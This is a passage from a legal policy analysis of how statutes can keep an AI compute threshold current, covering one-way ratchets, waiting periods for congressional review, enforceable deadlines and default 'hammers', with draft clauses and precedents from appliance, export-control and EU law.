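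Congress adopted the ratchet after a long struggle with a reluctant agency, as the Second Circuit recounted in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004). A 1975 act relied on labels and voluntary targets, and a 1978 act required the Energy Department to set binding standards. In 1983 the department decided that nine priority products needed no standards. Environmentalists sued over eight of them, and a court found the department's decision unsupported. Environmentalists and manufacturers then agreed on a compromise, which Congress enacted in 1987. It wrote the standards into the statute and allowed the department only to tighten them.

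A dispute over central air conditioners tested the ratchet. On January 22, 2001, the department published a rule that raised their minimum efficiency rating from about 10 to 13, giving manufacturers five years to comply. The incoming Bush administration postponed the rule's effective date, then suspended it indefinitely, and in May 2002 replaced the rule with a weaker one. The department argued that the ratchet didn't apply to a standard until its effective date had passed and the department had finished reconsidering it. It wrote this view into its regulations as a definition of "minimum required energy efficiency".

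The Second Circuit rejected the argument and held the weaker standard invalid. It ruled that the ratchet applies as soon as the department publishes a standard. Otherwise, the department could escape the limit indefinitely by postponing each new standard or starting another reconsideration. The court also refused to defer to the department's definition, because Congress was unlikely to have let an agency decide how far a limit on its own power extends.

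The ratchet effectively stopped the department from backtracking, but it did not force the department to act. The 2001 rule came from a review that Congress had told the department to finish by January 1994.

Later disputes concern changes that don't weaken a standard directly. In 2017 the Department of Energy widened its definitions of the light bulbs covered by federal standards, and it later withdrew the wider definitions. The *GSL DOE Reply Brief* defends the department's authority to withdraw them, while the opposing states' *GSL Definition State Brief* relies heavily on the 2004 decision. The department also created a separate class for fast dishwashers and put off setting an efficiency standard for it. A later administration repealed the class, partly because it thought the ratchet forbade it. A group of states sued to keep the class, and a brief published by the South Carolina Attorney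 General disputes the department's reading of the word "amend".

The word "amended" matters for the department's latest efforts. In May 2025 the department proposed a rollback of its standards for external power supplies, the adapters that run devices such as laptops. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *External Power Supplies Proposed Rollback Comments* is a joint response from seven groups, including the Natural Resources Defense Council, which brought the 2004 case. The ratchet forbids a weaker "amended standard", so a department can argue that withdrawing a standard doesn't amend it. Accepting that argument would be strange, because having no standard is weaker than having any standard, and the Second Circuit's reasoning points against it. But Congress could have avoided the argument by adding the words "or withdraw".

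An AI agency could similarly weaken the rule without raising the threshold. It could stop counting compute used for reinforcement learning, create a category of "research models" with no duties, or postpone a threshold cut that its previous leaders had published.

### A sample lower-only clause

The following clause closes these routes and gives the agency a short time to correct its own mistakes:

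> (1) The compute threshold is 10^26 operations.
>
> (2) The Secretary may by rule lower the compute threshold, but not below 10^24 operations.
>
> (3) The Secretary may not raise the compute threshold, with one exception. Within 12 months after publishing a rule that lowers it, the Secretary may reverse all or part of that reduction if the Secretary finds in writing that the rule covers models that do not present catastrophic risk.
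>
> (4) Notwithstanding any other provision of this Act or any other law, the Secretary may not exempt a class of models or developers from this Act or waive its duties for a class. The Secretary may exempt a single named model for up to 12 months if the Secretary publishes a finding, based on tests of that model, that it does not present catastrophic risk.
>
> (5) The Secretary may not change or withdraw a definition, create a category of models, or change the method of counting operations if doing so would release a model that this Act covers.
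>
> (6) Paragraphs (3) to (5) apply to a rule from the day the Secretary publishes it. Postponing or withdrawing a rule that lowers the compute threshold counts as raising the threshold.

Paragraph (3) is a compromise between a ratchet and full freedom to reverse. It lets an honest agency choose its best estimate instead of its most cautious one. It also lets a new administration undo cuts the previous administration made in its last months. If the appliance law had contained such a paragraph, the Bush administration could have weakened the air-conditioner standard openly until January 2002, but its replacement rule of May 2002 would have come too late. A drafter who worries mainly about capture should leave the paragraph out.

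Paragraph (4) refers to other laws because the SEC cited an exemption power from a different section of its statute. Some relief is still possible, but only for one model at a time. Under such a rule, the SEC would have needed 4,539 separate findings, repeated every year, to release the same managers. The act must also define catastrophic risk without mentioning the compute threshold, or the findings will be circular, like those in the FRONTIER Act.

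The clause gives the agency no way to reduce the burden if hundreds of harmless models pass 10^26. Congress could provide one by applying the expensive duties only to companies with revenue above a set amount, and letting the Secretary raise that amount with inflation as a stated exception to paragraph (4). Small companies would then face only the reporting duties, roughly the burden that investment managers have tolerated under Form 13F.

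If the threshold fell sixfold a year, it would reach the minimum of 10^24 operations in about two and a half years. Section 13(f) sets its minimum at one-tenth of its starting number, and a compute threshold with the same ratio would reach its minimum in 15 months. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price, a training run of 10^24 operations costs about $700,000, so a threshold that low would cover many small developers. That is acceptable if they only have to publish a report and disclose serious incidents. If the law requires a permit, 10^25 is a safer minimum, and Congress should expect to revisit it within a year or so.

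## Notifying Congress and waiting before a change takes effect

Floors, ceilings and one-way limits restrict which thresholds an agency can choose. Congress can also leave the choice to the agency and give itself time to object before a new threshold takes effect. How well this works depends on who must act to stop a change.

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce wants to raise a threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^27. The statute could contain any of these rules:

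| Rule | If Congress does nothing | What stops the change |
|---|---|---|
| Notice-and-wait | The change takes effect | A new law, passed in the ordinary way |
| Notice with fast-track disapproval | The change takes effect | A new law, but members can force a vote on it |
| Approval requirement | The change fails | Inaction by either chamber, or a presidential veto |
| Veto by one chamber or committee | The change takes effect | A vote of that chamber or committee alone |

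Congress doesn't act on most matters, so the most important question is what happens to the Secretary's change if Congress does nothing. Under notice-and-wait, the change can take effect even if most members oppose it, because they may never get to vote on it. If the law instead requires Congress to approve the change, it can fail for lack of a vote despite majority support.

A fast-track procedure makes it much easier to get a vote on a resolution. Senate leaders normally decide which bills reach the floor, and ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. Fast-track rules let members pull a resolution out of committee after a set number of days. They also limit debate, so a simple majority can pass the resolution.

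### INS v. Chadha and the two-thirds problem

Until 1983, Congress often gave one chamber, or a single committee, the power to cancel an agency's decision. The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha*. The case concerned an immigration statute that let either chamber veto a decision to suspend a deportation. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed a visa. In December 1975 the House vetoed that suspension and five others without debate or a recorded vote.

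The Court held that the House had in effect legislated, because its vote changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. The Constitution allows Congress to legislate only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the President, and a one-chamber veto does neither. Two weeks later the Court affirmed decisions that struck down similar vetoes over agency regulations. An agency would normally change a compute threshold by regulation.

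The other three rules in the table are still lawful. Under an approval requirement, Congress approves a change by passing an ordinary law, and under the two notice rules it can block a change only by passing one. In *Chadha* the Court distinguished the one-chamber veto from a "report and wait" rule that it had accepted in 1941.

Justice Byron White, dissenting, argued that the veto had let Congress delegate broad powers while keeping some control over them, and that without it Congress would have to delegate less or supervise less. Drafters today face roughly that choice. Writing a one-chamber veto anyway would be a mistake, because a court could strike it down and let the AI agency keep its full power without the veto. In *Chadha*, the Court removed the veto but left the Attorney General's power to suspend deportations. A drafter who insists on such a veto should add that the agency's power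 ends if a court strikes the veto down.

Because disapproval has to be a law, the President can veto it. If the President supports the agency's change, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to stop it, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so 34 senators are enough to save the change. The President will normally support the change, because the President can usually fire the agency head, who rarely makes a major change that the White House opposes.

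For decades, Congress has had a fast-track procedure for blocking arms sales, but the record is discouraging. In 1986 both chambers voted to block a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate again failed to override.

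Notice can still influence an agency in other ways, because committees can hold hearings and cut the agency's budget. Congress has kept writing clauses that require a committee's approval since 1983, and agencies often respect them despite their doubtful legality because the same committees decide their funding. But this pressure works best on an agency that needs money or goodwill from Congress, and it does little if the committee is as close to the industry as the agency is.

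### The Congressional Review Act as the default

Even if a statute has no notice provision, the Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. A "major" rule, generally one with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year, cannot take effect until at least 60 days later. The White House's regulatory office decides which rules are major. A change to a compute threshold might not count as major if it only affected reporting duties for a few dozen models, but it probably would if it triggered audit or permit requirements.

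Congress can disapprove any of these rules, major or not, by a joint resolution, which needs the President's signature or a veto override. After 20 days, 30 senators can force the resolution out of committee, and Senate debate is limited to ten hours. The House has no equivalent fast track. If an agency issues a rule near the end of a session, Congress gets a new review period in the next session.

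Congress used this power successfully only once in the act's first 20 years, then 16 times in 2017 and 2018. Nearly all of these resolutions overturned rules from the previous administration, so the new President was glad to sign them. Presidents Obama and Biden vetoed resolutions against their own agencies' rules, and Congress overrode none of those vetoes. The act is therefore a poor check on threshold changes, except those made in an outgoing administration's last months, when it works fairly well.

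Disapproval could also seriously limit later changes to a compute threshold, because the agency may not reissue a disapproved rule in "substantially the same" form unless a later law authorises it. Suppose an agency lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 and Congress disapproves. It is unclear whether the agency could then try 3 × 10^25, or return to 10^25 two years later, when better algorithms had made 10^26 far too high. A cautious agency might leave the threshold alone for years. An AI statute could prevent this by stating that disapproval of one number doesn't bar the agency from adopting a different number, or the same number after 12 months.

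### How much a wait costs

Suppose an agency sets exactly the right threshold for a law about capability on the day it sends its notice. With g as the yearly saving in compute, a wait of d days leaves the new threshold too high by a factor of:

g^(d/365)

| Wait | g = 4 | g = 6 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| 60 days | 1.26 | 1.34 | 1.64 |
| 180 days | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
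| Two years | 16 | 36 | 400 |

At the central estimate of sixfold a year, a 30-day or 60-day wait does little harm. It makes the threshold wrong by a factor of at most 1.34, which is smaller than the typical error in outside estimates of a model's training compute. The rulemaking before the notice does much more harm, because it can take 18 months. A 180-day wait is harder to justify, at least for a reduction.

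The way the statute counts days can matter as much as their number. If a clause requires 60 session days and Congress sits 150 days a year, the wait lasts almost five months, and the threshold ends up about twice as high as it should be. Calendar days are more predictable, but an agency can send its notice just before a long recess. A drafter could require 60 calendar days and add 30 if the notice arrives in August or after the year's final adjournment.

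An agency can also allow for the wait by choosing the threshold it expects to be right when the wait ends. For a 180-day wait and a sixfold drift a year, it would set the threshold 2.4 times lower than today's evidence supports. But it would then have to justify the threshold with a forecast, which opponents could challenge in court.

### Supercomputer exports and the 180-day wait

The best evidence on waiting periods comes from the supercomputer controls of the 1990s, because Congress imposed a long wait on changes to a fast-moving threshold and then cut the wait by two-thirds. Section 1211 of the 1998 defence authorisation act, whose amended text appears in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, covered exports to about 50 "Tier 3" countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS (millions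 of theoretical operations per second), and needed a licence if any of several agencies objected within ten days.

The President could change the 2,000 figure only after reporting to four congressional committees and then waiting, initially for 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security.

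President Clinton sent the first such report on July 26, 1999. It raised the notification level to 6,500 MTOPS because the administration had decided that computers below that speed were too widely available to control. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) put the new level into force on January 23, 2000. In February 2000, the administration announced another level to replace it.

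| New notification level | Announced | In force |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 MTOPS | July 1999 | January 2000 |
| 12,500 MTOPS | February 2000 | August 2000 |
| 28,000 MTOPS | August 2000 | Early 2001 |
| 85,000 MTOPS | January 2001 | March 2001 |

From the first announcement to the last, the level rose thirteenfold in about 18 months, a factor of between five and six per year. That is close to the central estimate for compute thresholds, though in the opposite direction. At that rate, each level was less than half what it should have been by the time its 180-day wait ended. The 28,000 level was affected most, because after its wait it could have been in force for less than two months.

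The direct burden of the delay was modest. For six months, exporters had to file notices and wait ten days before shipping computers that the government no longer thought it could control. The administration also chose to hold back a related change until the same date, so sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military customers still needed a licence until January 2000. If the statute had banned these exports instead of requiring notice, the six-month delay would have been a much greater burden.

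A less obvious problem was that the administration relied on anticipated computer sales rather than actual ones. Harold Johnson of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, testified in May 2000 that the levels announced in July 1999 roughly matched computers that manufacturers expected to sell in July 2000 (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers*, 2000). Johnson didn't blame the waiting period, and the administration used the same forecasts for levels that took effect at once. But a 180-day wait gives any agency a reason to regulate based on what companies say they will build.

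Congress gained rather little from the delay. In November 1999, with more than two months of the first wait left, GAO reported in *Export Controls* that the administration's July report did not fully meet the statutory requirements. The notification level still rose in January. Congress had required a justification but had not provided that an incomplete one would pause the waiting period. It blocked none of the four increases.

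Section 1211 also didn't delay changes to the more important threshold, a separate, higher level above which exporters needed a licence whether or not an agency objected. The administration raised that level for civilian customers from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS in August 1999 with no wait. A year later it raised the level to 28,000, again with immediate effect, as GAO noted. An AI statute could have the same gap if it required a wait for changes to the compute threshold but not for changes to a revenue test or an exemption.

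Computer exporters wanted a shorter period. At the May 2000 hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Fred Thompson, asked how short it could get before congressional oversight effectively ended. That October, Congress cut the wait to 60 days, not counting days after either chamber had adjourned for the session. The change applied only to later reports, so the 85,000 level was the first to have the shorter wait. Congress probably gave up little by accepting this, since it had not stopped any change during the 180-day wait.

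### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress is considering a similar clause for AI chips. Senator Jim Banks and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April. The bill would require a licence to export advanced chips to China and several other countries, and would ban exports of the most powerful chips. It defines both groups of chips by measures such as processing performance and memory bandwidth.

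An Under Secretary of Commerce could add to or modify those numbers on four conditions:

- At least 24 months have passed since the Secretary of Commerce sent Congress a document called the American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy.
- The change has no adverse impact on national security.
- At least 30 days before the change takes effect, the Secretary consults one committee in each chamber and sends them an updated strategy.
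- A committee of officials from several agencies approves the change by majority vote.

The requirement to consult Congress is a weak check because the Secretary doesn't need the committees' agreement, and the bill creates no fast-track vote on the change. The vote among agencies is probably a stronger check on capture, because a chipmaker that had won over the Commerce Department would still have to win over a majority of the agencies.

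The 24-month freeze would do far more than the 30-day notice to keep the numbers unchanged. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so if the Secretary took a year to write it, the first change could come no earlier than three years after enactment. If the right compute threshold for AI models fell sixfold each year, a three-year freeze would leave the threshold 216 times too high. Chip performance changes more slowly than that, and sponsors who distrust the Commerce Department may want the numbers to stay put, but a law on AI models should not include the same freeze.

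The freeze may restrict loosening the licence requirement more than tightening it. The requirement also covers any chip that the Commerce Department classifies under certain entries in its export-control list. The bill ties the method for calculating performance to a fixed date, but it doesn't do the same for those entries. The department might therefore be able to cover more chips immediately by widening an entry, but it could not exempt a chip that exceeds the thresholds in the bill. A court might instead decide that the updating clause is the only lawful way to change which chips are covered.

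Earlier and later versions show that the sponsors thought harder about licences than about definitions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), from December 2025, had an 18-month freeze and the vote among agencies, but required no notice to Congress before the numbers changed. For each licence, it required 30 days' notice and gave Congress a fast-track vote to block the sale. In June 2026 Representative Brian Mast proposed adding a revised text to the defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The revised text has the Senate bill's updating clause and lets Congress block licences by joint resolution, but it drops the fast-track procedure and still provides no joint resolution for blocking changes to the numbers.

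That seems backwards, because a licence covers one shipment to one buyer, while a change to the thresholds could release every chip of a given type. If Congress wants a chance to block a single sale, it has more reason to want a chance to block a threshold change.

Congress also has less than the full 30 days to pass a resolution blocking a licence, because both House texts require the resolution to be enacted within that time. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, so Congress would have to pass it in less than three weeks and then override any veto before the period ended. A drafter who wants a usable disapproval procedure should pause the 30-day period once both chambers have passed the resolution.

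The Senate bill also leaves a gap during recesses. If the Commerce Department notifies Congress of a licence between July 10 and September 7, the notice period doubles to 60 days, presumably because members are away for much of the summer. The bill has no similar rule for changes to the numbers in the definition, so the department could consult the committees in late July and make a change before most members returned.

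Senator Jim Banks' office announced in July 2026 that the Senate's defence bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*). The act is the main bill of the three on chips now headed for the final defence package. According to Faisal, it would give Congress 30 days to block licences for chips it doesn't ban outright. Leaders had not released the package's final text by December 4, so the updating clause could still change.

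### Approval in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, contains a true approval requirement. Developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing program. Those that refused could not release their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

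The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered systems by rule, but the rule "shall not go into effect" until Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. This requirement strongly protects against both capture and overreach, because the Secretary could not raise or lower the threshold alone.

The clause gives the Secretary almost no power, though, because Congress can pass a law with a new definition whether or not the Secretary has proposed one. The clause does add a detailed proposal from an agency that has tested the systems, which is useful but not very different from the yearly recommendations that California's Department of Technology makes under SB 53. The bill also doesn't create a fast track for the approving resolution, so a committee chair could ignore it and 41 senators could prevent a vote.

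Requiring Congress's approval matters most when the threshold has become too high. Developers who benefit from the outdated threshold can keep it in place by stopping Congress from approving a lower one. The testing program would last seven years unless Congress renewed it, and two years of inaction would make the threshold badly outdated.

It is reasonable to require Congress to approve large changes, since the Secretary could propose any new definition, including one that replaced training compute with test scores or revenue. The severe penalties also strengthen the case for leaving coverage to elected legislators. But the bill applies the same procedure to a routine adjustment from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25. It would be better to let the Secretary change the number after notifying Congress and to require approval only for replacing the test.

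If Congress does want to vote on every change, it should at least guarantee that the vote happens. It could require approval under a fast-track procedure that makes both chambers vote within, say, 60 days. A majority could still reject a lower threshold, but a committee chair could not block it by preventing a vote.

Congress has sometimes let decisions take effect unless it blocks them, because it expected to be unable to act itself. Closing a military base is unpopular with the members who represent the area, so Congress arranged for an independent commission's list of closures to go ahead unless Congress enacted a resolution rejecting the whole list. All five lists between 1988 and 2005 went through. Lowering a compute threshold is a similar decision, because the companies that lose from it will lobby harder than the public that gains.

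### Objections in the European Union

The European Union has the kind of veto that *Chadha* forbids in the United States. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the developer. Article 51(3) directs the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend this threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The article doesn't limit the direction or size of the change.

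Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts an amendment, and then notify the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. Either body can block the amendment by objecting within three months, or extend that period by another three. An objection requires a majority of all members in Parliament, or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. Neither body can rewrite the amendment, but either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt amendments. That power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

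An objection is a much more realistic threat in the EU than in Washington, because no president can veto it. If the Commission raised the threshold to please AI companies, a majority of Parliament could stop it even if every government supported the change. The same majority could also stop a reduction, so an industry that wanted to keep an outdated threshold could seek support in either Parliament or the Council. Parliament and the Council rarely object to the Commission's amendments, which may mean that the Commission avoids proposing anything they would reject.

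If the right threshold falls sixfold a year, the three-month period would leave a new threshold about 1.6 times too high, and the full six months about 2.4 times. But the wait ends early if Parliament and the Council both tell the Commission that they won't object, so an uncontroversial update could take effect within weeks. An American drafter can't safely copy this by letting congressional committees shorten a wait. A committee would then be deciding when a rule becomes law, which looks a lot like the legislative vetoes the Supreme Court struck down.

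### Waiting in one direction only

A statute can require a wait for some changes and not others. The Arms Export Control Act requires the President to notify Congress at least 30 days before removing an item from the Munitions List, the list of weapons and military equipment under the strictest export controls. The notice must describe any controls that other laws will still impose on the item. Adding an item requires no such notice. Section 1211 similarly required a 120-day wait after a report to Congress before a country could be removed from the list of those facing computer controls, but no wait before one was added.

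The Munitions List also shows how long notice can delay an administration without binding it. In February 2019 Senator Robert Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, placed a hold on a plan to move many firearms to a less strict list, citing the risk of 3D-printed guns. The hold had no legal force, but the Trump administration did not publish the final rule until January 2020.

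For a compute threshold in a law about capability, the natural choice is to delay increases and let reductions take effect quickly. The right threshold is falling, so raising the legal one is rarely urgent, and a mistaken increase exempts models that could be dangerous. A mistaken reduction mainly creates extra paperwork, and the affected companies can sue. If the law requires permits, reductions should also have a longer wait, because a mistake could then stop a company from releasing its product.

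The choice is less clear for a law aimed at the largest training runs. If those runs grow fivefold a year, a 180-day wait leaves the threshold 2.2 times too low when an increase takes effect. Some smaller developers would have to file reports for an extra six months, which is probably tolerable, but a 60-day wait would give Congress enough time to hold a hearing.

The FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay before an increase takes effect involves no congressional review. A one-directional clause for a capability law could put the same six months to better use:

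> (1) A rule that raises the compute threshold takes effect 180 days after the Secretary publishes it and sends Congress a report. The report must list the known models that the rule would release, state which duties under other laws would still apply to them, and explain why they do not present catastrophic risk. The 180 days do not begin until the report covers each of these points. (2) The Secretary may withdraw a rule that raises the compute threshold before it takes effect, without notice and comment. (3) A rule that lowers the compute threshold takes effect 30 days after the Secretary publishes it, notwithstanding section 801(a)(3) of title 5, United States Code, and applies to models whose training begins on or after that day. (4) A change to a definition, an exemption or the method of counting operations is a rule that raises the compute threshold if it would release a model that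 this Act covers.

Paragraph (1) includes the list of models because a committee can easily overlook a change from 10^26 to 10^27 but will probably notice the names of the models it exempts. Paragraph (3) has to mention section 801(a)(3), the Congressional Review Act's 60-day delay for major rules, because that delay would otherwise override the 30 days. Congress could still disapprove the reduction afterwards. Keeping the period to 30 days limits how many developers could rush to start training runs before a reduction takes effect.

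Paragraph (2) matters most around presidential elections. A new President takes office on January 20, and any increase published after about July 24 of the previous year would not yet have taken effect by then. The new administration could withdraw it without any action by Congress, let alone a two-thirds majority. A captured agency that wanted its increase to last would have to publish it before the final six months of the President's term, so voters and Congress would still have time to react.

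## Making the agency act and writing limits that courts will enforce

Floors, ceilings, one-way rules and waiting periods restrain an agency that tries to change the threshold, but they don't help if a captured or understaffed agency leaves an outdated one in place. Drafters therefore have to require the agency to act as well as limit what it can do, and both the requirement and the limits fail if a court can't enforce the wording.

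### What a court can order

A clause under which the Secretary "may" lower the threshold only permits the change, so no court can order it. "Shall" creates a duty, but courts enforce only some duties. In the leading case, *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a federal statute required that the Interior Department "shall continue to manage" certain wild lands so that they stayed suitable for preservation as wilderness. Environmental groups sued the department's Bureau of Land Management for letting people drive off-road vehicles there, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them.

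The Court held that a plaintiff can challenge inaction only if the agency has failed to take a discrete action that the law requires. The bureau had to protect these lands, but the law let it choose how. Judges who enforced that duty would have ended up supervising the bureau's daily work. A deadline for a specific rule is easier to enforce. A 1996 act gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) six months to write rules on connecting telephone networks, and the Court explained that a judge could have ordered the FCC to issue those rules promptly but could not have dictated their content.

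For a compute threshold, the decision has roughly these results:

| Wording | What a court can order if the agency does nothing |
|---|---|
| "may lower the threshold" | Nothing |
| "shall keep the threshold up to date" | Probably nothing, because the duty is too general |
| "shall decide by March 1 each year whether to lower the threshold" | A decision, which can be to leave the number alone |
| "shall by March 1 each year set the threshold by the following formula" | A rule that applies the formula |

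A duty to decide is worth having even if the agency can decide to do nothing, because once it publishes a refusal with reasons, critics can ask a court to overturn the refusal as arbitrary. The FRONTIER Act creates such a duty through a review every two years, but only on whether to raise the thresholds.

But agencies often miss deadlines. R Street Institute's *Federal agency compliance with congressional regulatory deadlines* counts more than 1,400 missed deadlines between 1995 and 2014, and estimates that agencies met fewer than half of the deadlines Congress set. They met nearly 80% of the deadlines courts set, so lawsuits help. But courts disagree about what to do when an agency misses a statutory deadline, and Karkkainen and others have looked for remedies that don't depend on judges. If Congress sets no deadline, the agency only has to act within a reasonable time. Courts then weigh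 factors such as danger to health and the agency's other priorities, and the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay* warns that the result is hard to predict.

Someone must also sue, and a plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury. That is easy for a company that a lower threshold would newly cover, but much harder for a member of the public who fears a model that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

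A plaintiff who wins a suit to make the agency act must still wait for it to write the rule. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports agency estimates of six months to more than four years for a rulemaking, with an average of three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration. If the right threshold falls sixfold each year, one that was right at the start would be about 530 times too high after three and a half years. Congress can shorten the wait by letting the agency issue an interim rule first and take comments afterwards.

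### Defaults that take effect on silence

Congress can write into the statute what happens if the agency misses its deadline, so that it doesn't have to rely on a lawsuit. Lawyers call a harsh default of this kind a "hammer". The best-known example is in the 1984 amendments to the federal hazardous-waste law, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers.

The amendments banned companies from disposing of certain wastes on land unless EPA found that the ban wasn't needed to protect health and the environment. The ban took effect after 24 months for solvents and dioxins and after 32 months for other listed wastes, including strong acids and liquids with high levels of arsenic or mercury. EPA could exempt a disposal method for untreated waste only with proof "to a reasonable degree of certainty" that nothing would leak out for as long as the waste stayed hazardous.

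For the remaining wastes, Congress set consequences for missed deadlines in two stages. EPA had to deal with a third of the wastes within 45 months, two-thirds within 55 and all within 66. If it missed either of the first two deadlines, companies could put the overdue wastes in a landfill or waste pond only if the site met the standards for new facilities and the waste's producer certified that no practical treatment was available. If EPA missed the last deadline, the statute banned land disposal of any wastes the agency had not dealt with.

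The hammer gave companies that buried their waste a reason to want a rule quickly, because they faced a ban unless EPA finished its work. Under an ordinary deadline, they would have saved money every month that EPA did nothing. EPA issued its rule for the last group in 1990, at about the time the final deadline fell. That is a good result for an agency that had at least 44 deadlines to meet under the same amendments (Mastrodimos 2023). But it is one case, and deadlines that tight can also produce hasty rules.

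SB 1047's default of 10^26 operations was much weaker, because developers would have lost nothing by the agency's silence. A hammer for a capability law should lower the number instead:

> (1) By March 1 of each year, the Secretary shall publish a rule setting the compute threshold for the 12 months that begin on June 1.
>
> (2) If the Secretary misses that date, the compute threshold falls on June 1 to one-quarter of its previous level, but not below 10^24 operations, and stays there until a later rule takes effect. If a court sets a rule aside, the same number applies from 60 days after the judgment.
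>
> (3) The Secretary may set a threshold above the number in paragraph (2) only after finding, from tests of models trained with amounts of compute between that number and the proposed threshold, that such models do not present catastrophic risk.
>
> (4) For the first 12 months, a model that this Act covers only because of paragraph (2) is subject to the reporting duties alone.

If the Secretary published nothing for three years, the threshold would fall from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^24. With a sixfold annual drift, it would then be 3.4 times too high, compared with 216 times without the automatic cuts. The cut is fourfold a year because that was the lowest of the estimates from the three LLaMA families, and an automatic cut should err on the small side. If algorithms stopped improving, the threshold would be 64 times too low after three years, but the Secretary could correct it at any time with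 a rule.

Paragraph (3) stops a captured agency from avoiding the default by republishing 10^26 every year. The agency could still run easy tests, but critics with standing could challenge its finding, and if they won, the threshold would fall.

Paragraph (2) also discourages lawsuits meant only to cause delay. Suppose the threshold was 10^26 last year and the agency sets it at 5 × 10^25. If a developer gets a court to throw out the rule, the threshold falls to the default of 2.5 × 10^25, which is worse for the developer. A developer would gain by suing only if the agency had set the threshold below the default. *Statutory Hammers* (2026) urges Congress to use strong defaults partly because regulated companies have become good at delaying and defeating rules in court.

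Sylvester (2024) prefers strict judicial enforcement of ordinary deadlines to hammers. That may be right for most rules, since a hammer can burden companies that had nothing to do with the delay. But a compute threshold loses accuracy too fast to wait for a lawsuit, and the two-stage design reduces the burden on those companies. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, proposes rewarding agencies that meet deadlines instead of punishing those that miss them. That might help an honest agency that is short of staff, but not a captured one.

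A hammer also lets an agency that wants to overreach do so simply by missing the deadline. Congress should therefore choose a cut and a floor that it would accept if the agency never acted.

### Whether an agency can keep the number current

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubt that even a competent agency could keep a compute threshold useful. The agency would have to define training compute precisely while training methods were changing. They list some of the questions it would face:

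- Does the total include the compute that generated synthetic training data?
- If a training run fails and restarts from a saved checkpoint, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute used to run it count?
- If a covered model discovers a better algorithm, does the law also cover a small model that the developer trains with it?

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that each question has possible answers. But they worry that there are too many, so states with the same threshold could cover different models, companies could exploit the differences, and regulators would have to audit training runs to catch companies doing so. They also argue that expert updates can't fix a poor proxy. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding in 2024, but SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it.

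They would rather regulate companies than models. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They expect this figure to need fewer updates, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and legislators without technical training can follow spending more easily.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their approach. The first is that a company might evade regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that evasion by one of a handful of famous firms would be obvious. The second is that dangerous capabilities might spread to developers far behind the frontier. They concede that their approach might then be inadequate, and that they have no very good answer for regulating those developers.

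That concession matters a great deal for a law about capability, because a company could soon match today's frontier models while spending far less than $1 billion. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, and computing power also gets cheaper, the compute cost of that capability falls about ninefold a year. Spending $1 billion a year also no longer distinguishes the leading companies, since Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

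Part of the criticism loses its force if the threshold is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose. But Ball and Ramakrishnan are right about counting, and their list is a good reason not to freeze the counting method in the statute. They also suggest what they call a sensible intermediate step, in which training one model above 10^26 operations would bring the company's wider activities under the law, including its security and internal governance. This compromise would keep some of the problems of a compute threshold.

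### Whether Congress must set a numerical limit

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not hand that power to an agency. In practice, courts ask only whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether that principle must include a number.

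The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay for it, and the FCC decides how much they pay. The statute sets no maximum and directs the FCC to collect what is "sufficient". The advocacy group Consumers' Research argued that these payments are taxes, and that Congress must cap a tax or fix its rate.

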